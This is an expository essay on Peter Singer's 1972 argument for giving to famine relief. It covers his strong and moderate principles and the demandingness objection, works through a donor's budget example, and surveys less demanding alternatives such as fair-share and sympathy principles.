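# Moderate beneficentrism and the 10% pledge as a response to Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality"

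## What did Singer ask of affluent people in 1972?

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries ought to give away far more of their money than almost any of them do, and that keeping it is wrong, though most people would call it ungenerous at worst. The essay became one of the most influential in applied ethics. Few readers accept its full conclusion, and philosophers have since proposed several weaker ones. One took the form of a public pledge to give 10 percent of income to effective charities. Another is moderate beneficentrism, Richard Yetter Chappell's name for the view that helping others effectively should be one of several serious aims in a person's life. Judging whether these weaker versions are reasonable requires a fairly exact account of Singer's original claim.

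Singer's argument concerns beneficence, which means doing good for others, including strangers. *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a spectrum from small duties, such as helping someone through a heavy door, to the self-sacrifice of saints and heroes. Philosophers disagree about where on that spectrum duty stops, and Singer argued that it extends much further than most people think.

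### The occasion

Singer was a young lecturer at Oxford in 1971. In an essay for the John Templeton Foundation, David Edmonds writes that the legal scholar Ronald Dworkin invited Singer to contribute to a new journal, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. Edmonds adds that Singer had been reading the *Sunday Times* reports on refugees from East Pakistan, now Bangladesh.

By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made at least nine million people destitute, and many were living in camps in India. Singer reported that keeping the refugees alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and that all donors together had given about £65 million. Britain, one of the more generous, had given £14.75 million, while its unrecoverable spending on the Concorde airliner already exceeded £275 million. Before the essay appeared, India went to war so that the refugees could return home. Singer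 added a footnote saying that this did not affect his argument, since Bengal was only the most acute of many such emergencies.

### The argument, premise by premise

Singer wrote in continuous prose and left some steps unstated. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in their *Study Guide* to the essay, supply the missing ones. In slightly different words, their version runs:

1. It is very bad when people suffer or die for want of food, shelter or medical care.
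2. By giving to effective charities instead of buying things, we can prevent some of this.
3. Many of the things we buy have no moral significance, so we could do without them and lose nothing that matters morally.
4. Anyone who can prevent something very bad at no morally significant cost ought to do so.
5. So we ought to give to effective charities instead of making those purchases.

Singer does not defend the first premise. Readers who reject it, he remarks, need not continue.

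The second is a claim of fact, and Singer spends several pages on doubts about it. Some people held that private giving lets governments escape their responsibilities. He thought it more likely that a government whose citizens gave nothing would conclude they did not care. Others held that famine relief only postpones starvation while populations grow. Singer took this more seriously than most writers would now, but he concluded only that, if it were true, people should fund population control, so they would still have a duty to give. Chappell and Meissner reject the worry outright, on the ground that saving lives in poor countries does not lead to overpopulation.

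In the third premise, Singer leaves each reader to decide what counts as morally significant. His example of something that does not count is buying new clothes to look well dressed rather than to keep warm.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which Singer illustrates with an example. He imagines walking past a shallow pond and seeing a child drowning in it. He ought to wade in, though his clothes will get muddy, because muddy clothes are insignificant and the child's death would be very bad. (Later versions, including the one Edmonds tells, replace the mud with ruined shoes.) Chappell and Meissner point out that the case counts against the view that morality requires only that we not harm people. The passer-by did not push the child in, and walking on would leave the child no worse off than if nobody had come along, but almost everyone thinks it would be wrong.

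### Two principles

Singer states his principle in two strengths.

- **The strong principle.** If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing "anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it.
- **The moderate principle.** If we can prevent something *very* bad without sacrificing "anything morally significant", we ought to do it.

The moderate principle differs from the strong one in two ways. It covers only very bad harms, which makes little difference where the harm is starvation. The second difference matters much more. Under the strong principle, a person may decline to help only if her loss would be comparable to the harm she would prevent. Under the moderate principle, she may decline if she would lose anything morally significant, however great the harm.

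If the rescuer at the pond would lose a hand, the moderate principle does not require the rescue, because that is a significant loss. The strong principle does require it, unless a hand is comparable in importance to a child's life. In Singer's own example the rescuer only gets muddy clothes, so both principles require the rescue, and he introduces the example as an application of the moderate one. Readers can therefore feel sure about the pond without accepting the strong principle, although popular accounts often present the pond and the strong principle together.

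The strong principle implies the moderate one, because anything comparable to a very bad thing is surely significant. An objection can therefore defeat the strong principle without defeating the moderate one.

Both principles concern only preventing bad things, so neither requires anyone to make well-off people happier. By sacrificing something of comparable importance, Singer means causing something comparably bad, failing to promote a comparable good, or "doing something that is wrong in itself". The last condition allows for the view that some acts, such as theft, are wrong whatever good they do.

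This is one reason the argument does not depend on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, counting everyone equally. Singer was a utilitarian, but he did not make a duty to maximise happiness one of his premises. In a later postscript, included in Giving What We Can's online copy of the essay, *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, he explains that he wanted to persuade people who were not utilitarians, so he let readers decide for themselves what is morally significant.

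### Distance and other people

Applied consistently, the principles cover far more than rescuing a child from a pond, because neither makes an exception for victims who are far away or for cases where many others could help. Singer argues that neither exception is justified.

Singer argues briefly that treating people impartially rules out discounting someone for being far away, even if we are more inclined to help a person in front of us. He grants that distance once mattered indirectly, because a donor in an English town could judge what her neighbours needed but not what a village in Bengal needed. He thought relief organisations with trained staff on the spot had mostly removed that excuse. Chappell and Meissner imagine that the pond is in another country and you can save the child by pressing a button that costs you some money. It is hard to believe that the border makes it acceptable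 not to press. The case seems to be good evidence that distance itself doesn't matter morally, though someone could still hold that a personal encounter creates a special claim, and Singer says little to rule that out.

Singer also argues that your duty to the child is no smaller if other people stand around the pond doing nothing. He then considers the most plausible argument he can find for the opposite view: if everyone in my position gave £5, the refugees would have enough; I have no reason to give more than others in my position; so I need give only £5. This conclusion doesn't follow, because the premise supposes that everyone gives, but most people do not. The argument shows only that I would owe £5 if the others gave £5 too.

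A further objection to this reply is that if everyone reasoned as Singer does and gave nearly everything, the relief fund would have far more than it could use, and much of the sacrifice would be pointless. Singer answers that this could happen only if people all gave at about the same time without expecting one another to. Otherwise, those who give later can see how much is still needed and owe only that. How much each person owes therefore depends on what others actually give, and the amount is large mainly because so few others give anything.

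### Duty and charity

Most people class a gift to famine relief as charity. They praise the giver and do not condemn those who keep their money. Philosophers call such an act supererogatory, meaning good to do but not wrong to leave undone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), the idea began in Catholic theology and entered modern secular ethics only in 1958, with J. O. Urmson's article "Saints and Heroes". Urmson's leading example was a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others.

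Singer denies that giving up unneeded clothes to donate the money is supererogatory, meaning good but not required. If the moderate principle is true, a person who buys the clothes instead of giving has done something wrong. Singer allows that other acts, such as making people as happy as possible, might be supererogatory. He objects to where the line between duty and supererogation is drawn for affluent people.

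Urmson had suggested that duties exist to forbid conduct that would make life in society intolerable. Singer accepts that this may explain why people condemn theft but excuse indifference to foreigners, since a society can survive the indifference. But he argues that explaining the distinction does not justify it. He also considers the worry that people faced with a very strict moral code will abandon it entirely, and replies that standards shape what people find possible. Where a rich man who gives 5 percent is considered very generous, a proposal to give half will naturally look absurd. He adds that the worry bears only on what we should require of others, not on what each of us ought to do. Defenders of the 10 percent figure later rely on this distinction.

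### How far the giving goes

Singer thinks the strong principle is correct and sees "no good reason" to prefer the moderate version. He offers the moderate version to show that even a principle he considers undeniable would change how people live.

Singer writes that under the strong principle, we should give until we reach "the level of marginal utility", the point at which another gift would hurt the giver as much as it would help the recipient. Marginal utility is the extra well-being a person gets from one more unit of money. It falls as income rises, so a hundred dollars helps a hungry person far more than a rich one. Singer accepts that giving this much would bring a donor close to the material circumstances of a Bengali refugee. He also concludes that we ought to be working full time to relieve suffering of this kind. To the complaint that this is too much to ask, now known as the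 demandingness objection, he answers that our ordinary standards may be at fault.

Under the moderate principle, people may stop giving earlier, and Singer declines to say at what point. He does claim they would have to give enough that the consumer society would slow down and perhaps disappear. He mostly welcomes this, but he worries that a country that gave away 40 percent of its national product might shrink its economy so much that it ended up giving less than it would have at 25 percent. The 1972 paper recommends no percentage for individuals, though Singer's later work does.

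### One donor, a thousand dollars at a time

Suppose a woman in the United States lives alone on $40,000 a year after tax. Women in Academia Report's *The Persistent Gender Gap in Median Income in the United States* (2025) gives a median 2024 income of $44,870 for single women living alone. That figure is probably before tax, so she is an ordinary earner. She gives in steps of $1,000. GiveWell, which researches what charities achieve per dollar, reports in *Our Top Charities* (2025) that the four programmes it recommends save a life for an average of $3,500 to $5,500. Each step gives her roughly an 18 to 29 percent chance of saving someone. The budget below is invented, and a different one would move the boundaries.

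| Gifts in the year | Income left | What she gives up | Moderate principle | Strong principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | $34,000 | Clothes, takeaways and gadgets she would hardly miss | Give | Give |
| 7 to 11 | $29,000 | A yearly trip to see old friends, and her choir | Unclear | Give |
| 12 to 18 | $22,000 | Savings for old age or for having a child | Stop | Give, on Singer's reading |
| 19 to 25 | $15,000 | A flat of her own, a car, dental care | Stop | Give, on Singer's reading |
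| 26 to 38 | $2,000 | Most of her food and housing | Stop | Give, unless it destroys her capacity to earn |

The first difficulty for the moderate principle is the word "significant". Each giver judges whether something like a choir matters morally, so someone who sincerely thought that fashionable clothes did could give nothing. The philosopher John Arthur raised this objection, and Singer partly conceded it in the postscript that Giving What We Can reprints. He still thought that most people spend a good deal on things they consider trivial, but he now called the moderate principle "too weak" because people could avoid the duty too easily.

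Chappell and Meissner suggest settling such cases by asking whether she would let a child drown in the pond to keep her expensive wardrobe. This test works well for clothes, but it would classify the choir and $4,500 of retirement savings as insignificant almost as easily, since few people would openly choose either over a drowning child. Anyone who decides what is significant this way is comparing losses with lives, as the strong principle requires.

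A second difficulty comes from repetition. She might give up nothing important by making the seventh gift alone, or the eighth alone, but making both means giving up the choir. If she gave ten dollars at a time, no single gift would seem significant, and she could go on until she had almost nothing. How much she owes should not depend on the size of each gift. Chappell and Meissner therefore judge each sacrifice as part of a pattern, which leaves her broad room for the projects she cares about most. That seems the only workable reading, though Singer's wording does not settle it. On Singer's reading, the strong principle largely avoids the problem because a smaller gift also does proportionately less good.

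Its uncertain term is "comparable". For a utilitarian, hardly any of her losses down to the last rows matter as much as a one-in-five chance of saving someone's life, so she keeps giving. The modern counterpart of Singer's refugee would be one of the 811 million people who, by the World Bank's count for 2026, live on less than $3 a day. That line is in international dollars at 2021 prices (Our World in Data, 2025) and comes to about $1,100 a year. Her thirty-ninth gift would take her below it. In practice she would have to stop long before that, because nobody can hold down an American job on $2,000 a year, and a donor who loses her job gives nothing the year after. Singer allows for this when he says that people who wear themselves out become less effective. Someone who is not a utilitarian might stop even sooner, if she thinks that raising a child of her own is comparable in importance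 to saving a stranger's child.

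## Can a moral demand be false because it asks too much?

On Singer's reading, the strong principle would have the woman on $40,000 a year give away nearly everything she does not need in order to keep earning. Most people who hear this think Singer must have gone wrong somewhere, even if they cannot say which premise fails. Philosophers have turned that reaction into an argument, the demandingness objection:

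1. If the strong principle is true, an affluent person acts wrongly when she stops giving before a further gift would cost her something comparable to the harm it prevents.
2. Some affluent people who stop well before that point do nothing wrong.
3. So the strong principle is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Singer accepts only the first and rejects the second. A reader who is more confident in the strong principle than in the second premise can also reject that premise and conclude that nearly everyone is doing wrong. The objection is therefore only as strong as the support for its second premise.

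Most philosophers aim the demandingness objection at consequentialist theories such as utilitarianism, which hold that the right act is always the one with the best overall outcome. Toby Ord (2014) points out in *Global poverty and the demands of morality* that Singer's principle is weaker, since it does not require anyone to make a large sacrifice to spare a stranger a slightly larger loss. But because so much suffering can be prevented cheaply, the two views require an affluent person to give similar amounts, and most arguments about one apply to the other.

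Ord distinguishes three forms of the objection that a moral demand asks too much. The first is that nobody could bring themselves to give so much. The second is that asking for so much makes people give less, which Singer treated as a question about what to ask of others. The third is that morality could not plausibly demand so much.

He answers the psychological objection by pointing out that some people do give away very large shares of their income. Giving this much doesn't take constant willpower either, because someone who has just read about preventable suffering can set up a standing order with her bank, after which cancelling is harder than continuing to give. This is good evidence that people could give much more than they do, but weaker evidence that they could live as the strong principle requires, since a standing order is little help to someone facing forty years without a car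 or dental care. Still, if some people could not manage it, that would excuse only them, and everyone who could would still have the duty.

### Why the demand seems too high

*Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, by David Sobel, one of the objection's main critics, gives perhaps the most vivid case for it. It describes how Harriet Tubman escaped slavery in Maryland, then went back between 13 and 19 times to lead out 70 to 300 others, despite seizures from a childhood head injury and rewards for her capture. She could probably have made one more trip. Consequentialism implies that she acted wrongly if she could have done more good, and Singer's strong principle probably implies it too, since one more trip would have risked one life to free several people. Sobel calls this criticism of her outrageous, and it is hard to disagree.

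The example supports the second premise as stated, but only barely. Even if Tubman did enough, a person who gives 1 percent of a comfortable salary may not, and people who raise the objection usually want to defend lives like that person's.

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, Bernard Williams tried to explain what is wrong with such demands. One of his examples is George, a chemist who strongly opposes chemical and biological weapons. George can have a job developing them, and if he turns it down, a more zealous chemist will take it. A utilitarian would tell him to accept the job and work slowly.

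Williams argues that people are happy mostly because they care about things other than happiness, such as a person, a cause or a career. He calls the deepest of these "commitments", and says a utilitarian should want people to have them. But when a utilitarian decides what to do, his own commitments count only as one set of satisfactions among all those he can affect. If other people's projects outweigh his, he must drop his own. His life then depends on what everyone else happens to be doing, and he can no longer see his actions as coming from his own convictions. Williams thinks it absurd to ask this of someone, and describes it as an attack on that person's integrity.

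Singer treats other people's failure to give as a plain fact about the donor's situation. On Williams's view, she would have grounds for complaint, because their neglect would determine whether she can sing in a choir, save money or have a child.

Williams's examples do not settle how much an affluent person must give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* observes that George thinks taking the job would be wrong, rather than good but beyond his duty, so his case is only partly about how much he would have to sacrifice. In Williams's other example, a traveller called Jim can save a group of prisoners by shooting one of them. Venkatesh notes that Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right about what Jim should do. Williams was objecting to the way utilitarians reach such answers, and he explicitly set aside the question of how to limit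 an apparently boundless duty to improve the world. Most of what an affluent person spends money on, such as takeaways, isn't a commitment in Williams's sense, so giving it up wouldn't threaten their integrity.

Other philosophers argue more directly for moral options, which are permissions to do less good than one could because doing more would require a personal sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several of these arguments. Samuel Scheffler argues that people see the world from a personal standpoint as well as an impartial one. From the personal standpoint, their own projects matter more because they are theirs, and he thinks an adequate morality should reflect that. Fiona Woollard argues that our bodies, time and belongings would not really be ours if we had to hand them over whenever someone else could benefit slightly more. Frances Kamm and others hold that people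 who always had to do what is best overall would matter only as a means to good outcomes.

Shelly Kagan, who defends very demanding moralities, suspects that such arguments merely restate the conviction that we have options, meaning that morality sometimes permits us to do less good than we could. That seems a fair criticism of Scheffler, since people also care more about those who look like them, and few would want morality to reflect that. Woollard's argument is harder to dismiss. We think people have some authority over their own bodies, and that authority would seem to mean little if any greater need could override it. It is less clear that people have similar authority over the last $5,000 of their salary.

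Garrett Cullity has tried to show that a morality without options contradicts itself. Suppose it is wrong for the donor to spend $1,000 on her own pleasures. If she gives it away, the people she helps may spend it on their own pleasures, which should be equally wrong. But surely she can't have a duty to help others do wrong. Richard Arneson replied that a pleasure can be good for someone even if he was wrong to pursue it, and that the money brings more good to poorer people. This seems to remove the contradiction.

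### Duties that cost even more

Against the complaint that the demand is too high, Ord mainly argues that most of us already accept more demanding duties. Suppose the police in the United States have arrested you for a murder you did not commit, and you will probably be executed. You could escape only by killing the arresting officer, who is innocent. Killing the officer would be wrong, even though you may die if you don't. Similarly, slave owners had a duty to free their slaves even if it ruined them.

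York (2024), in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness*, offers a case that is closer to helping. Villagers take turns keeping watch at night. If attackers come, the guard must blow a horn, which wakes the village and draws the attackers to her. She must blow it even if she will die, and even if attacks come every few nights. York concludes that no fixed limit on sacrifice can be right, and that a demand can be excessive only in relation to the reasons for meeting it. *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2017) agrees that a large loss of well-being is not by itself a good objection to a moral theory.

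These cases refute the claim that morality never requires people to give up their lives or fortunes, but they give Singer less support. The prisoner has a duty not to kill, the slave owner has to stop wronging people, and the guard agreed to a bargain that protects her on every other night. None of these cases involves a duty to make a great sacrifice for strangers whom one has not harmed and to whom one has promised nothing. An example that supported the strong principle would have to show that someone plainly must give up something like both legs to save a drowning child, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is controversial whether such sacrifices are required.

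Ord also says he has never heard anyone call Christian ethics too demanding, though St Basil told the rich in the fourth century that their spare bread belonged to the hungry. This is weak evidence. Ord himself suggests that philosophers may not know these texts, or may think God is entitled to ask more. Some of the Christian writers he quotes also promise the giver salvation, which makes the sacrifice much smaller. Aquinas, whom both Singer and Ord cite, says that people owe the poor what they have "in superabundance", which seems closer to the moderate principle than the strong one.

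### Surprising facts

Ord thinks the demand surprises us because the facts behind it are surprising. The claim that we ought to give away much of our income combines a moral principle with facts about how much suffering a donation can prevent. Few people expect to be able to prevent so much suffering at so little cost. When the conclusion sounds wrong, they blame the principle, even though they found the facts hard to believe.

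If that were the whole explanation, the objection should fade once people learn the facts. But many moral philosophers have known them for decades and still think the demand excessive. A better test is a case with no surprising facts. In one such case, you walk past pond after pond, each with a drowning child you can save, and rescuing them all would leave you no time for anything else. Many people deny that you must keep rescuing them for the rest of your life. They can see each child, so their reaction can't come from ignorance of what a rescue achieves.

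Part of Ord's diagnosis passes the test. Very few people would say that you could stop rescuing children after the second pond, or spend only one afternoon a year at the ponds. These intuitions probably imply that affluent people should give much more than they do now, and the best explanation for why they don't may well be that they can't see the effects of their donations.

### Letting people die for luxuries

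Ord then asks whether less demanding views require too little. He argues that anyone who rejects the strong principle must accept the Principle of Extreme Liberty, his name for the claim that we may sometimes let others suffer great harms to secure "incomparably small benefits" for ourselves. To avoid giving away much of our income, we would also have to accept a Principle of Luxury, that we may sometimes let others die so that we can have more luxuries. He finds both principles supremely implausible.

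The first step does not follow. The strong principle is false if a person may, in even one case, refuse a sacrifice that is less than comparable to the harm it would prevent. The case of the rescuer who would lose a hand could be one, since nobody would call keeping a hand an incomparably small benefit. So a person can reject the strong principle, keep the moderate one, and accept neither of Ord's principles.

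The Principle of Luxury is a more serious problem for people who want to stop at a modest percentage. If the woman on $40,000 gives 10 percent, she still spends about $2,000 a year on things she would hardly miss. At GiveWell's figures, donating that money would have a 36 to 57 percent chance of saving a life. She could point out that Ord's principle includes the word "sometimes", and that letting someone die for a gadget is easier to defend after giving $4,000 than after giving nothing. But a passer-by who rescued a child yesterday may not leave another to drown today to keep his clothes clean. Ord's argument makes it hard to defend the particular things she keeps, though it does not show that she must give until she is poor.

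### Joe's kidney and Sally's life

Sobel asks what makes the demand a demand on one person and not on another, rather than trying to show that it is acceptable. In *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (2007), he gives the example of Joe, who has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one, and Sally, who will die unless she gets one of them. Most people think Joe may refuse, and someone who presses the demandingness objection will say this is because giving up a kidney is such a large sacrifice for him.

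But under a morality that lets Joe refuse, Sally loses her life. If the size of the loss were what mattered, she would have the stronger complaint. To side with Joe, we have to assume that losses a morality requires people to bear count for more than losses it allows people to suffer when nobody helps them. Consequentialists deny this, so anyone who assumes it has rejected consequentialism before objecting that it demands too much. Sobel concludes that we should reject the theory on other grounds or not at all.

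Chappell endorses this argument in *Is Consequentialism More Demanding?* (2016). He adds that so-called moderate views of beneficence are extremely burdensome for the worst off, much more so than consequentialism is for the rich. His later case for moderate beneficentrism therefore can't depend on how much the rich would have to sacrifice.

Sobel considers several ways to repair the objection. One is to say that consequentialism demands too much because it never gives the helper a break, but famine and disease are just as constant for the people who suffer from them. Another is to count only the costs that a person must impose on herself. A morality could then become less demanding by requiring other people to take Joe's kidney by force instead of requiring Joe to donate it, and that change would not make it a better morality.

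Woollard offers a more promising repair in *Dimensions of Demandingness* (2016). She holds that morality should require only what we can reasonably expect of people. Sobel replies with a case in which Sally could save herself by stealing Joe's kidney. We expect her not to, even though she will die without it. If we can reasonably expect that of her but can't reasonably expect Joe to donate, that must be because harming people is worse than failing to help them, which is again a separate reason for rejecting consequentialism. Woollard grants that people treat burdens differently in different kinds of case, but she thinks each difference has its own explanation.

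The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disputes Sobel's claim on different grounds. A duty not to kill, even to save your own life, is demanding, although it requires you only to let yourself die. So the demandingness objection can't be just the old distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Whether a duty is demanding depends only on how it affects the person who has it. This shows that demandingness is separate from the distinction between doing and allowing, but it doesn't answer Sally's question of why only the effects on Joe should matter.

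Sobel seems right, then, that the size of a sacrifice cannot by itself explain why Joe may refuse. But the strong principle is still open to doubt, because our sense that a demand is excessive might be evidence that a theory has missed something, such as people's authority over their own bodies. Sobel allows for this modest version of the objection.

The modest version depends on how far we can trust the intuition. Braddock (2013), *Defusing the demandingness objection*, argues that the intuition's causes are unreliable and that we are not justified in relying on it. Sobel raises a related suspicion that comfortable people find it natural for their own comfort to count for more. That gives me some reason to doubt my judgement that I may keep buying takeaways, but little reason to doubt that Tubman did enough, which is not convenient for anyone who has done far less to believe.

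### Wrong, or only worse?

Case (2016), in *Rethinking Demandingness*, argues that a moral theory is demanding if it implies that we have most reason, all things considered, to do burdensome things. So far the objection has concerned what is wrong, which he thinks misses what troubles people. His analogy is a burdensome law that nobody enforces and everyone considers useless. The law requires a great deal on paper, but nobody has much reason to obey it, so it is not a demand worth worrying about.

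Some consequentialists hope to escape the demandingness objection by adopting scalar consequentialism, on which acts are only better or worse than one another, never wrong. Case replies that the theory is just as demanding as before if it still gives us a decisive reason not to murder for profit, because it then gives us an equally decisive reason to donate all our disposable income. By contrast, McElwee argues in *Demandingness objections in ethics* that the objection applies mainly to what a theory requires, not to how it ranks actions.

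Suppose someone tells the donor that keeping her choir isn't wrong, but that she has most reason to leave it and give away the money. McElwee would say that morality no longer demands this of her, and Case that it still does. McElwee's account better fits the objection as people usually make it, because they object more to the charge of wrongdoing, and the blame and guilt that go with it, than to hearing that they could do better. (Case answers that a consequentialist need not link wrongness to blame.) But Case has identified a problem for anyone who wants to weaken Singer's conclusion, which is that calling further giving optional brings little relief if the balance of reasons still favours it every time.

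The distinction also allows the strong principle to be true while the donor can still sensibly keep her choir. Sobel suggests that morality may require more than a person has most reason to do. Williams reached a similar position in later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*. He complained that once we accept general duties to do good, they fill every idle hour, and we then need a spurious "duty to myself" before we may do what we wanted. He held that considerations other than obligations can outweigh an obligation. This position helps someone who wants to live reasonably, but it doesn't show that she does no wrong.

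Chappell mentions willpower as another possible measure. It would explain why only Joe has a complaint, since he, unlike Sally, would have to make himself act. But by that measure, Ord's standing order would remove much of the demand without leaving the donor any richer.

### What a defender of moderation still needs

The size of the sacrifice can't justify a weaker duty, because York's guard has a duty to give up her life and Sally loses more than Joe would. A defender of moderation needs to explain why a person's own life should have a special place in her decisions. Woollard's argument about what belongs to us seems to be the best candidate, though it is stronger for kidneys than for money.

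That reason must not justify too much. Kagan objected to Scheffler that if I may give my own interests extra weight, I should be allowed to harm other people to advance those interests, as well as leave them unhelped. So a moderate needs a separate duty not to harm, and must explain why my interests do not weigh against it in the same way. She must also ensure that the permission does not cover a passer-by who lets a child drown to keep his clothes clean.

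Even then, she has no specific figure for how much we must give. The judgement that Tubman did enough is compatible with a duty to give half of one's income or a twentieth, and philosophers' rival principles set very different limits. Alternatively, she could stop claiming that the strong principle is false and defend a lower figure as the most useful thing to ask of people. Ord's view is compatible with this, since he suggests 10 percent as a public standard but holds that we may owe much more.

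## Which principles would require less than Singer's?

Singer himself offered the first alternative to the strong principle. His moderate principle excuses any sacrifice that is morally significant. Philosophers have paid it much less attention than the strong one, perhaps because Singer did not favour it. But it is the natural starting point for someone who wants a real but limited duty, and its faults help to explain why others have proposed different principles.

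### Expensive tastes

Arthur objected that people could excuse themselves from the moderate principle by deciding that their luxuries matter. Akova (2023) argues in *Moral Significance and Overpermissiveness* that the principle excuses too much even when everyone judges correctly what matters to them.

The argument needs a definition of "morally significant", which Singer never gave. Akova tries out four, all in terms of welfare. If any gain or loss counts, the principle requires almost nothing, because even a new perfume gives its buyer some pleasure. If only crossing a critical level of welfare counts, a gain of two units can be significant for someone just below that level, while a gain of eight is not significant for someone who remains below it. On a third definition, a loss is significant when it is close in size to the good it would do. This gives odd results too. Selling a cheap present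 you would hardly miss, to buy a friend something she would enjoy slightly more, would be a significant sacrifice, but selling a present from a dying relative and grieving over it for years would not be, provided that a poor person gained far more than you lost. Akova settles on a simpler definition, that a thing is morally significant to a person if losing it would considerably reduce her welfare.

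Suppose a rich couple take a luxury holiday twice a year at the resort where they met. At first the holidays made them only slightly happier, but after ten years they treasure the trips and would be very unhappy to miss one. Their equally rich neighbours have turned down the same holidays for ten years and given the money to poverty charities. The moderate principle requires the neighbours to go on giving, since they would hardly miss the resort, but it no longer requires the couple to give up their holidays. Akova objects that the couple have escaped a duty by indulging themselves, and that the neighbours carry a heavier burden only because they did not indulge themselves.

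A defender of the moderate principle can answer that the early holidays were wrong, since the couple would have lost almost nothing by staying at home. Akova agrees, but points out that this does not make the holidays they take now wrong. The proposed remedy is an extra rule, the Principle of Permissiveness. Under this rule, people in a world with very bad things in it ought not to follow lavish pursuits that they have deliberately cultivated, even if those pursuits have become morally significant.

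The case against the couple is convincing, but the remedy seems to pick out the wrong feature. A woman whose parents took her to the resort every summer didn't deliberately cultivate the pursuit, so she would keep her exemption. Her holidays and the couple's are hard to defend because of how many people the money could help. Akova recognizes this too, and objects that the moderate principle doesn't take that number into account. But if the number counts, the moderate principle becomes something like the strong one. Akova also doesn't say how expensive a pursuit must be to count as lavish. A woman living on $40,000 a year probably has no such pursuits, so the extra rule wouldn't require her to give more.

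### Doing one's share

Singer rejected the argument that each person need give only £5 because £5 from everybody would be enough. Liam Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, defends something close to it. He thinks people who call utilitarianism too demanding do little more than defend the status quo. He sees the theory's real fault as unfairness, because those who do what it requires must also take on the shares of those who do nothing. He holds that the demands on someone who complies "should not exceed what they would be under full compliance".

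DiGiovanni (2012), in *Against Collective Consequentialism*, breaks the calculation into three steps. You first imagine a world in which everybody does as much good as possible, then estimate how well off you would be in it, and finally do as much good as you can in the actual world without ending up worse off than that.

DiGiovanni's crude formula for a fair share is the cost of solving the problem divided by the number of people able to help. If the 811 million people below the World Bank's line of $3 a day had no income, bringing them up to it would take about $888 billion a year. Assuming that a billion people can afford to contribute, each would owe $888, or 2.2 percent of a $40,000 income. The true cost is probably a good deal lower, because most people below the line already have some income and a dollar buys more in poor countries than in rich ones. But the calculation also leaves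 out inflation since 2021 and the cost of getting the money to people.

A share of this size would be easy to bear, but Murphy's principle requires more than the formula implies. Under full compliance, everyone does as much good as possible, so people would not stop giving once the poorest had $3 a day. Somebody living on $4 a day would still gain far more from another dollar than the woman on $40,000 would lose by giving it. The transfers would continue until they did as much harm as good, perhaps because they had begun to shrink the economies that paid for them, as Singer feared. Her limit under Murphy's principle is therefore well above $888, and calculating it would require a model of the world economy.

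The best-known objection uses a variation on Singer's pond case. In DiGiovanni's version, you and a stranger come across two drowning children, and each of you could easily save one. The stranger walks off. Your fair share was to save one child, so it seems you may leave the other to drown. Murphy has a partial answer. If you have already ruined your shoes rescuing one child, going back may leave you no worse off, and then his principle does require it. So DiGiovanni adds an expensive watch, which you would ruin only by rescuing the other child. The second rescue would now leave you worse off than if the stranger had helped, so under Murphy's principle you may let the child drown. Noggle (2009), in *Give Till It Hurts?*, retells a larger case from Richard Arneson, in which a hundred people are drowning and a hundred bystanders stand next to a hundred life preservers. If Mel throws one and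 nobody else helps, she has done her duty on Murphy's view.

Horton (2011) reports in *Fairness and Fair Shares* that Murphy accepts this result about the second child. Fairness doesn't seem to justify it. You would have a legitimate complaint against the stranger, but the child would have a much more serious one against both of you.

Horton wants to keep Murphy's complaint while avoiding this result. Murphy had conceded that utilitarianism is not unfair in the ordinary sense, since it requires the same of everyone. Horton disagrees, and gives the example of a prison warden who promises extra rations for a month of extra work, then demands a second month before handing them over. The warden is unfair even if he treats every prisoner this way. But fairness is normally one consideration among several, and it matters more when more is at stake. A ruined watch is a small unfairness, and a child's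 life easily outweighs it. If making up for other people's neglect would take most of your income, the unfairness might be serious enough to release you from the obligation.

This is a clear improvement, and it explains why somebody can resent having to do more than her share and still have to do it. But it also means we can no longer calculate how much she must give. Once the woman has given her $888, another few thousand dollars would still save a life. On Horton's view, she must weigh that life against the unfairness of having to pay to save it, but the view does not specify which outweighs the other.

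Tim Mulgan raises a different problem, which DiGiovanni discusses. Each rich person's share is 2,500 times as large if 2,500 million people are starving instead of one million, and 1/2,500 as large if 2,500 million people are rich instead of one million. Mulgan thinks these numbers should not matter to someone who already knows what her own money can do. DiGiovanni answers that they matter a great deal if fairness does, so the objection assumes that Murphy is wrong. This is true, but it is still hard to accept that the woman's share falls when a million people in another country grow rich and give nothing, even though no poor person is better off. Slater (2021), in *Miller's Tale*, thinks a related objection by Garrett Cullity is fatal to the theory.

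### Keeping a worthwhile life

In 2004 the philosopher Richard Miller proposed looking at how much a person cares about people in need rather than at each opportunity to help them. His principle of sympathy requires her to care enough that giving more, out of greater concern, would create a significant risk of making her own life worse, but it does not require her to care more than that. As Slater explains, a life gets worse in Miller's sense when someone no longer has the means to pursue, "enjoyably and well", a worthwhile goal that she identifies with and could not easily give up. Small disappointments do not count, but developing a taste for music or exploring good food can be such a goal.

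The principle has an advantage over Singer's. It applies to the woman's way of living as a whole, so she does not have to justify her choir each time she could have given ten dollars.

Miller derives it from the idea that an act is wrong only if nobody who respected all people equally could have chosen it. Equal respect, he argues, does not require equal concern. He imagines a daughter who loves to express her taste through how she dresses. Her father could buy her plain, warm clothes and save several children's lives by giving the difference to an aid agency. Miller thinks the father may buy her the clothes she likes. Doing so shows that he values their relationship, and does not imply that her life is worth more than that of a child in Mali.

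Miller still expects most affluent people to give much more than they do. Someone who follows the principle might buy an expensive shirt only occasionally, in a sale, and send the money she saves to Oxfam. The woman on $40,000 would presumably give up the takeaways and gadgets but keep the choir. This is close to what the moderate principle requires on Akova's reading, and it is open to the same complaint about expensive tastes.

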